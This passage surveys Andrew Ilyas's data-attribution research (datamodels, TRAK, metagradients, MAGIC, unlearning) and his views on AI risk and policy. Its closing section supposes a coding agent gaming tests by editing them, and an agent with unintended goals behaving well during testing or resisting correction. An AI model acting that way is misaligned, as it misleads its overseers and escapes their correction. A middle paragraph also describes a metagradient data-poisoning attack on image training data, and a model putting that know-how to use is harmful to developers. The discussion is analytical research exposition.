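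The datamodels had learned only from random subsets, so removing chosen images was a harder test. The authors removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, picked in five ways, and retrained. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. So the weights predict the effects of removing images, which a developer needs to know when changing the training data.

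### What the weights revealed

Many of the model's correct predictions depended on very few training images. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test photographs, the researchers used datamodels to choose which training images to remove. For about half of the photographs, removing at most 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make the average retrained model wrong. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best of the other methods they tried needed more than 600. If an attacker mislabelled well-chosen training images instead of removing them, 35 per test image would be enough for half of the test set.

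The largest positive weights usually belonged to similar-looking images of the same class, and the largest negative weights to similar-looking images of other classes, like the dog in the example. To check for overlap between the training and test sets, Ilyas and his coauthors showed paid annotators each test photograph next to the ten training images with the highest weights and asked which ones came from the same scene. For roughly 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, more than half of the annotators found such an image. A model can score well on these photographs by remembering its training images, so they are a poor measure of how it will handle new images.

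Subset size affects which relationships datamodels detect. If a test photograph has twenty near-copies in the training set, a half-size subset will contain about ten of them, and adding or removing one makes little difference. A 10% subset may contain only one or two, so each matters a lot. For some photographs, datamodels fitted to 10% subsets found near-copies that datamodels fitted to 50% subsets missed. A weight of zero therefore doesn't prove that an image is irrelevant, because similar images may have the same effect.

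The weights can also show which patterns a model uses, a question the work on adversarial examples left open. Ilyas and his coauthors used each photograph's list of weights to describe it, counting two photographs as similar if they depended on the same training images. The main directions of variation in these lists picked out groups that shared a visible trait, such as pose or colouring. When they retrained without the training images most important to a group, accuracy on that group fell, so the models were using the trait that people could see.

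### TRAK: the same prediction from a few models

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is feasible only if each takes seconds. An older approach, the influence function, needs only one trained model. It uses calculus to estimate how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. It works well for simple models but was unreliable for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of only 0.037 for a standard version.

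Ilyas and his coauthors developed TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel). It replaces the network with a model simple enough for an exact theory of how training data affects its output, then applies that theory.

The method first approximates the network by a straight line around the weights θ* that training arrived at:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

Here f(z; θ) is the network's output on example z when the weights are θ. The gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change with a small change to each weight. Once the output is a linear function of the weights, training the network becomes a form of logistic regression that takes each example's gradient as input instead of the example.

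But a gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, and there can be millions or billions of weights. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list φ(z), with 20,000 numbers for CIFAR-10. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that such random projections nearly preserve how closely any two gradients align if the lists are long enough.

The third step estimates what would happen without each training example. Retraining would move the weights to a new best position, and TRAK calculates a single correction step towards it, using a formula that the statistician Daryl Pregibon published for logistic regression in 1981. In simplified form, the score of training example i for input z is

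φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Φ is the table of compressed gradients for the whole training set, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the right answer on example i. The score is large when changing the weights to fit example i would also change the output on z. The inverse in the middle reduces the score if many other training examples push the weights in the same direction, because they would make up for example i if it were removed. The last factor is close to zero for examples the model gets right with near certainty, since these hardly affect its weights.

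Two networks trained on the same data can behave differently by chance, so TRAK averages its calculations over several networks, each trained on a random subset. TRAK can then set the smallest scores to zero, for the same reason that datamodels penalise having many nonzero weights.

An appendix to the 2023 paper compares how many minutes the two methods take on one A100 processor. The paper uses the language model BERT for QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question.

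| Task | TRAK: models | TRAK: minutes | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models | Datamodels: minutes | Datamodels: LDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

On ImageNet, the computation took about two days for TRAK and a year for datamodels. Datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK with more computation, so the comparison doesn't show that TRAK is more accurate in general.

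The LDS of 0.199 isn't directly comparable with the correlation of 0.99 in the 2022 paper. The earlier datamodels for half-size subsets drew on 300,000 networks instead of 5,000, and the measured margins were averages over 100 networks instead of five, which removes more of the random variation. The LDS also compares subsets separately for each photograph, so it isn't raised by some photographs being easier than others. A score of 0.271 still leaves much of the order of the subsets unexplained, and TRAK was a clear advance mainly over other methods that need similar amounts of computation.

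Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on a language model with 300 million parameters. They used a benchmark of short texts, each labeled with the facts it states, and tried to identify which texts had taught the model a given fact. TRAK was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding texts that state the fact, scoring 0.42 against 0.77 on a scale up to 1. The researchers then removed the texts each method had picked and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% after removing TRAK's picks, 10% after removing the keyword search's picks, and 12% after removing the texts the benchmark labeled as stating the facts.

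A model can apparently learn a fact from texts that never state it. The authors suggest, for example, that the sentence "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" might help a model work out that someone from Korea is Korean. A search engine can therefore find a source that supports a model's answer, but not the training data that caused the model to give it.

### Which approximations hold up

The TRAK paper justified its approximations mostly by their results. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) worked out how much error each approximation adds. It defined the true influence of a training example as the change in the model's output after retraining without that example. It then compared two extreme cases: a test input identical to the training example, where the influence should be large, and an unrelated input, where it should be small.

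When the training set is large, the error from the single correction step is negligible compared with the influence itself. The error from the straight-line approximation can be as large as the influence, so the scores can be far off in absolute terms and may rank the training examples in the wrong order. But TRAK can still distinguish the most influential examples from those that hardly matter, because large influences still get large scores and small influences get small ones.

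Random projection can destroy even this distinction. Compressing gradients from d entries to k shrinks the large influences in proportion to k/d but the small ones only in proportion to √(k/d). For example, compressing gradients to a hundredth of their length would divide the large influences by about 100 and the small ones by about 10. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues compared the 5th percentile of the large influences with the 95th percentile of the small ones. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.42 with k = 150, 0.89 with k = 50 and 0.42 with k = 20. A ratio below 1 means that the two groups overlapped.

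How far this applies to large networks is unclear, because the main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples and modern networks usually have many more. Experiments on CIFAR-10 did show a similar pattern, however. Park and colleagues had compressed the gradients of their 300-million-parameter model to 4,000 numbers, a far smaller share than any in the simulation, and still found texts that mattered. They had also found that enlarging the projection raised the LDS up to a point and then lowered it, perhaps because some compression filters out noise. The theory gives a good reason to try several projection sizes, but it can't yet predict which is best for a large network.

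For practical purposes, TRAK's scores are thus safer for picking out a few important training examples than for predicting exact outputs.

### Removing harmful data and forgetting chosen data

A model can be accurate on average but do badly on a particular group of inputs. A common remedy is to balance the training set so that every group is equally represented, but this can mean discarding a lot of data, and it requires a group label for every training example. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), which Ilyas co-wrote, instead uses attribution to find and remove the training examples that most lower accuracy on the group. The method improved accuracy on such groups by removing only a small number of examples, and it needed no group labels for the training data. In one case, the paper's rule of thumb for how many examples to remove gave too high a number, so Ilyas and his co-authors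 chose the number by checking accuracy on separate validation data.

Machine unlearning starts from a set of training examples that someone has already chosen, such as the photographs of a person who has withdrawn consent. The developer wants the model that training without those examples would have produced, but wants to avoid retraining from scratch. A model that had never seen a particular photograph of a dog would probably still recognise the dog, so training the model to get the chosen photographs wrong would be a mistake.

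*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which Ilyas co-wrote, uses data attribution to predict what the retrained model would output, then adjusts the existing model until its outputs match. In the example with four images, forgetting image A would mean adjusting the model until its margin on the cat photograph fell from 1.5 to −0.5. Ilyas and his coauthors proved that this method, called datamodel matching, outperforms several step-by-step unlearning methods in a simple convex setting, where training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. They also report strong results on harder, non-convex problems, where earlier methods had failed thorough tests. Because the model is adjusted to match predicted outputs, any error in the attribution carries over into it, so better attribution methods would directly improve the unlearning.

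## Gradients through training and the research agenda at Carnegie Mellon

TRAK relies on approximations because tracing a training example's effect through a real training run took too much computation for all but small networks. In 2025, Ilyas, Engstrom and their coauthors made that calculation practical for models with up to two billion parameters. They used it first to choose training data and, a month later, to attribute a model's outputs to training examples. Ilyas was at Stanford when the two papers appeared, but he had done the work at MIT, with support from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

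### Differentiating through a training run

TRAK's gradients describe the effect of small changes to a network's weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses metagradients, which describe how the finished model's performance would change if the developer slightly changed a choice made before training, such as how much each training example counts.

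Suppose a model is a single number s, which starts at 0, and one training example pulls it towards 10. The example has weight w, and each training step adds 0.5 · w · (10 − s) to s. With w = 1, two steps take s from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. Increasing w slightly would increase the second step at a rate of 0.5 · (10 − 5) = 2.5. It would also increase the first step at a rate of 0.5 · (10 − 0) = 5, but the second step halves that gain, because the pull is weaker when s is closer to 10. The metagradient is therefore 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.

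For a real model with T training steps, the same calculation is

∇f(z) = Σₜ (∂f/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂z)

Here z is the list of choices, f is the final performance, sₜ is the state of training before step t, and hₜ is the rule that turns sₜ into sₜ₊₁. The first factor is how much a change at step t affects the final performance, and the second is the direct effect of the choices on that step.

The program calculates these terms from the last step to the first, and each term requires the state at that step, like the 5 in the example. Standard software for calculating gradients stores the result of every operation, which would take terabytes even for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Storing only the state after each step takes much less space, but still too much for a large model.

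The paper's method, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the others by running parts of the training again. With 1,024 steps, for example, the program could divide the run into 32 segments and save only the state at the start of each. It would then repeat the last segment, use its 32 states, delete them, and move to the previous segment. It would never hold more than about 64 states. For longer runs, REPLAY divides the segments into smaller segments. With T training steps and k segments at each level, storage grows roughly in proportion to k · logₖ(T), and the number of extra training steps in proportion to T · logₖ(T). The repeated steps have to match the original ones exactly, so the researchers fixed the order of the data and every random choice.

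An exact metagradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, many of the metagradient values were infinite. In such routines, a slight change in the setup can greatly change the course of training, so the gradient at one setup is a poor guide to the results of similar setups.

They therefore looked for versions of training that respond more smoothly. To test a version, they trained it three times, with the setup unchanged, changed slightly, and changed twice as much in the same direction. They checked whether each internal number moved the same way both times, and averaged the results into a score from −1 to 1, giving more weight to the numbers that moved most. On CIFAR-10, the score rose when they widened the network, scaled down its final outputs, and moved batch normalization to before each layer's nonlinear step. The smoothest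 versions lost only a little accuracy.

### Choosing training data, and poisoning it

Metagradient descent uses these gradients to improve the training setup step by step. To choose training data, it starts with a random selection, trains a model, and estimates for each example whether one more copy would raise or lower the error on a set of target questions. It then picks a random share of the examples, adds or removes one copy of each according to these estimates, and trains again.

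The researchers tried this on the smallest version of DataComp, a competition in which everyone uses the same training algorithm and the same pool of captioned internet images, and chooses only which images to train on. The score is an average over 38 tests. Metagradient descent roughly doubled the previous leader's improvement over unfiltered data. However, its target questions came from spare examples of the competition's own tasks, and a developer might not always have such examples. The result therefore shows more about how well the method can fit data to a known goal than about how well it would find data that are good for everything.

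They also chose data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, to follow instructions. In the table, LESS is an earlier data selection method. MMLU tests general knowledge and BBH tests reasoning.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All available data | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

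These gains are small, and the method showed signs of overfitting. It adjusted 270,679 counts, one for each available example, to reduce the error on only a few target samples.

The same gradients are more powerful when used to attack a model. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that the resulting model would be as inaccurate as possible. Accuracy on new images fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same rules. A real attacker can't make the victim use a smooth training procedure, so the researchers also tested the altered images in an ordinary training run, where accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

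### MAGIC

If the choice before training is the weight of each training example, the metagradient is exactly the influence function that TRAK and similar methods approximate. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used REPLAY to calculate it. The predicted output for a new list of weights w is

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1)

where 1 stands for the original training set, with every example at full weight. In the example with one number, this predicts that lowering w to 0.9 would bring the final value down to 7.0, and the true value is 6.975. It also predicts that removing the example would leave 2.5, when the true value is 0, because nothing would then pull the number away from its starting point. In a training set of 50,000 images, removing a single image is a small change, so the prediction can be good. Removing a fifth of them is a large one.

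Training runs differ by chance, so datamodels and TRAK predict what a newly trained model would do on average. MAGIC instead predicts what one particular model would have done if it had been trained on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights, the data order and everything else that is normally random, which makes a perfect prediction possible in principle.

The researchers compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC, another approximation of the influence function, on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a small GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change in error.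 The other two methods' predictions were so far off that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

Part of this gap probably comes from the change in question, since TRAK was built to predict an average over training runs. But an LDS near 1 is striking even without the comparison. It means that most of the error in influence functions in these experiments came from the approximations, and a linear prediction is accurate enough for small changes to the data.

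The method works less well for large removals, and its scores were lower when the researchers removed 20% of the data. They also tested only random removals. A developer would usually want to remove chosen examples, such as all the photographs from one source, and the effects of those examples may add up in less regular ways.

The amount of computation MAGIC needs depends on the number of queries, meaning outputs that someone wants to explain, because each query needs its own metagradient. Computing one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 photograph, MAGIC is much faster than TRAK, which has to process the whole training set for several models first. But for all 10,000 test photographs, MAGIC would need as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, while TRAK would need hardly more than it does for one. *Data Attribution via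 Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the metagradients for many queries as one large table and recovering them together.

MAGIC also requires the whole training run: the data, their order, the starting weights and code that reproduces every step. An outside auditor would rarely have these. If training isn't smooth enough, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest running it normally for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation, but MAGIC then can't account for the data used in those steps. The largest model they tested has two billion parameters, far below the scale of commercial language models, and they trained only a small set of parameters added to it. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC to the way a model acquires abilities during training, reports that one of the quantities MAGIC carries back through every step grew too large for the computer to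 represent over a full run.

### Other work since 2025

By then, data attribution had become its own research field. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2023 and 2024. Ilyas, Georgiev, Engstrom and Park gave a tutorial called "Data Attribution at Scale" at ICML 2024, another major conference.

Two of Ilyas's 2025 papers apply these methods to new areas. *DataMIL* uses datamodels to choose training data for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* is about testing how much a model reveals about its training data. An auditor adds test records, called canaries, to the training set, then tries to tell from the trained model which ones it was trained on. The paper uses metagradients to design the canaries, much as the poisoning attack used them to design harmful images. Other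 researchers have also begun to build on these tools. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded robot movement affects performance on the intended task, to guide what data to collect next.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* deals with an earlier stage, labeling the data. Its title adapts a term from learning theory and refers to a guarantee that, with high probability, only a small share of the labels in a dataset are wrong. Another paper from 2025 followed language models through the 2024 US election season, a way to study how their answers change while people are using them.

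*AI Supply Chains*, a 2025 paper that Ilyas co-wrote with Hopkins, Cen and others, looks at products that combine components from several companies. A hiring tool, for example, may rely on one firm's program for summarising résumés, which relies on another firm's language model. The paper uses two case studies to argue that such chains complicate AI development and regulation. The chains also complicate data attribution, since the company that sees the hiring tool fail probably has no access to the language model's training run.

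The paper on language models' explanations by Zhu and colleagues, which Ilyas wrote with three others at Carnegie Mellon and several researchers elsewhere, shifts the focus from developers to users. Readers' accuracy in judging answers is a poor measure of whether explanations help them spot wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who believes everything will judge 90% of its answers correctly without spotting any of the wrong ones.

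The researchers therefore sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a reader could judge it correctly without the explanation. Their score is readers' accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. A reader who believes everything gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, and so scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

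Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. For the larger experiments, the researchers used three language models as readers. The models' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the paper calls high but many statisticians would call moderate.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to give the least useful explanations, and the difference came mainly from wrong answers. Training on people's preferences between answers may contribute to this. After developers trained Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, in this way, its score on the hardest-to-spot wrong answers in school arithmetic fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes every explanation more fluent, including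 those for wrong answers.

Two methods helped by giving the reader evidence that the original explanation lacked. For mathematics, the model compared its answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies, and for factual questions it used an outside fact-check. Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence didn't help.

### Adversarial examples and AI risk

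Ilyas's clearest public statement on AI risk is in his Future of Life Institute profile, *Andrew Ilyas*. He writes that AI models are gaining influence while remaining "for the most part unpredictable", so people may discover their harms too late. He considers predictability fundamental to AI benefiting humanity in the long term. He also calls the behaviour behind adversarial examples a "direct microcosm of the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He argues that classifiers had a "perfectly valid" way of viewing the data that did not match the human one.

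The comparison fits because unintended behaviour arises when training rewards a measurable result but leaves open how the system achieves it. A classifier that relies on a faint texture is doing what its training rewarded. Similarly, a programming agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to aim for that, even by changing the tests, instead of aiming to write code that works. As long as passing the tests and writing working code usually go together, an ordinary evaluation will not reveal which aim the agent learned. The experiments on non-robust features are unusually clear evidence that this can happen.

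A classifier that relies on a texture doesn't have that texture as a goal, because it only assigns labels and doesn't act to bring about a world with more of the texture in it. An agent with an unintended goal could plan over many steps, and if it understood its situation well enough, it could have a reason to behave well during tests or to resist correction. It might also seek out situations in which its goal and its developers' intentions would lead to different actions, whereas a classifier usually encounters such a mismatch because an attacker created it.

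The remedies also differ, because researchers can specify in advance a set of changes, such as tiny shifts in pixel values, that should not affect a classifier's answer, and can use it to reduce the classifier's reliance on non-robust features. Nobody has an equally simple description of everything an agent should not do. Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples are bugs that don't correspond to any useful feature, which makes them a worse match for the alignment problem. Ilyas's comparison therefore gives a good reason to expect systems to learn things their developers did not intend, but little help in judging how dangerous that would be in a capable agent.

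Data attribution could help a developer find which training examples led to an unintended behaviour. But MAGIC starts from a number that measures the behaviour, so someone must first notice the behaviour and find a way to measure it.

Ilyas's published views on regulation are mostly about economic power. In spring 2023 he co-wrote several posts for the blog *Thoughts on AI Policy*. The first, *On AI Deployment* (2023), argued that policy debates pay too little attention to who deploys AI systems and how. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) warned in *Who will provide AI to the world?* that a few companies might come to control the large models on which other products depend, and that governments should not simply trust the market to prevent this. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) asked regulators in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* to watch how those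 companies set prices, pass on legal liability, change their models and favour some customers over others. They also wanted competition authorities to be sceptical when such companies buy firms further down the supply chain.

That August, the blog published three proposals for regulating AI, but Ilyas did not co-write them. He did help with Madry's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Madry (2023) proposed labels for AI-generated content and a duty on providers of powerful AI services to identify their clients and report suspicious activity. Madry thanked Ilyas but spoke in a personal capacity, so the proposals are weak evidence of what Ilyas thinks. In the posts he co-wrote and his statement to the Future of Life Institute, Ilyas does not predict when very advanced AI will arrive or take a position on pausing its development.
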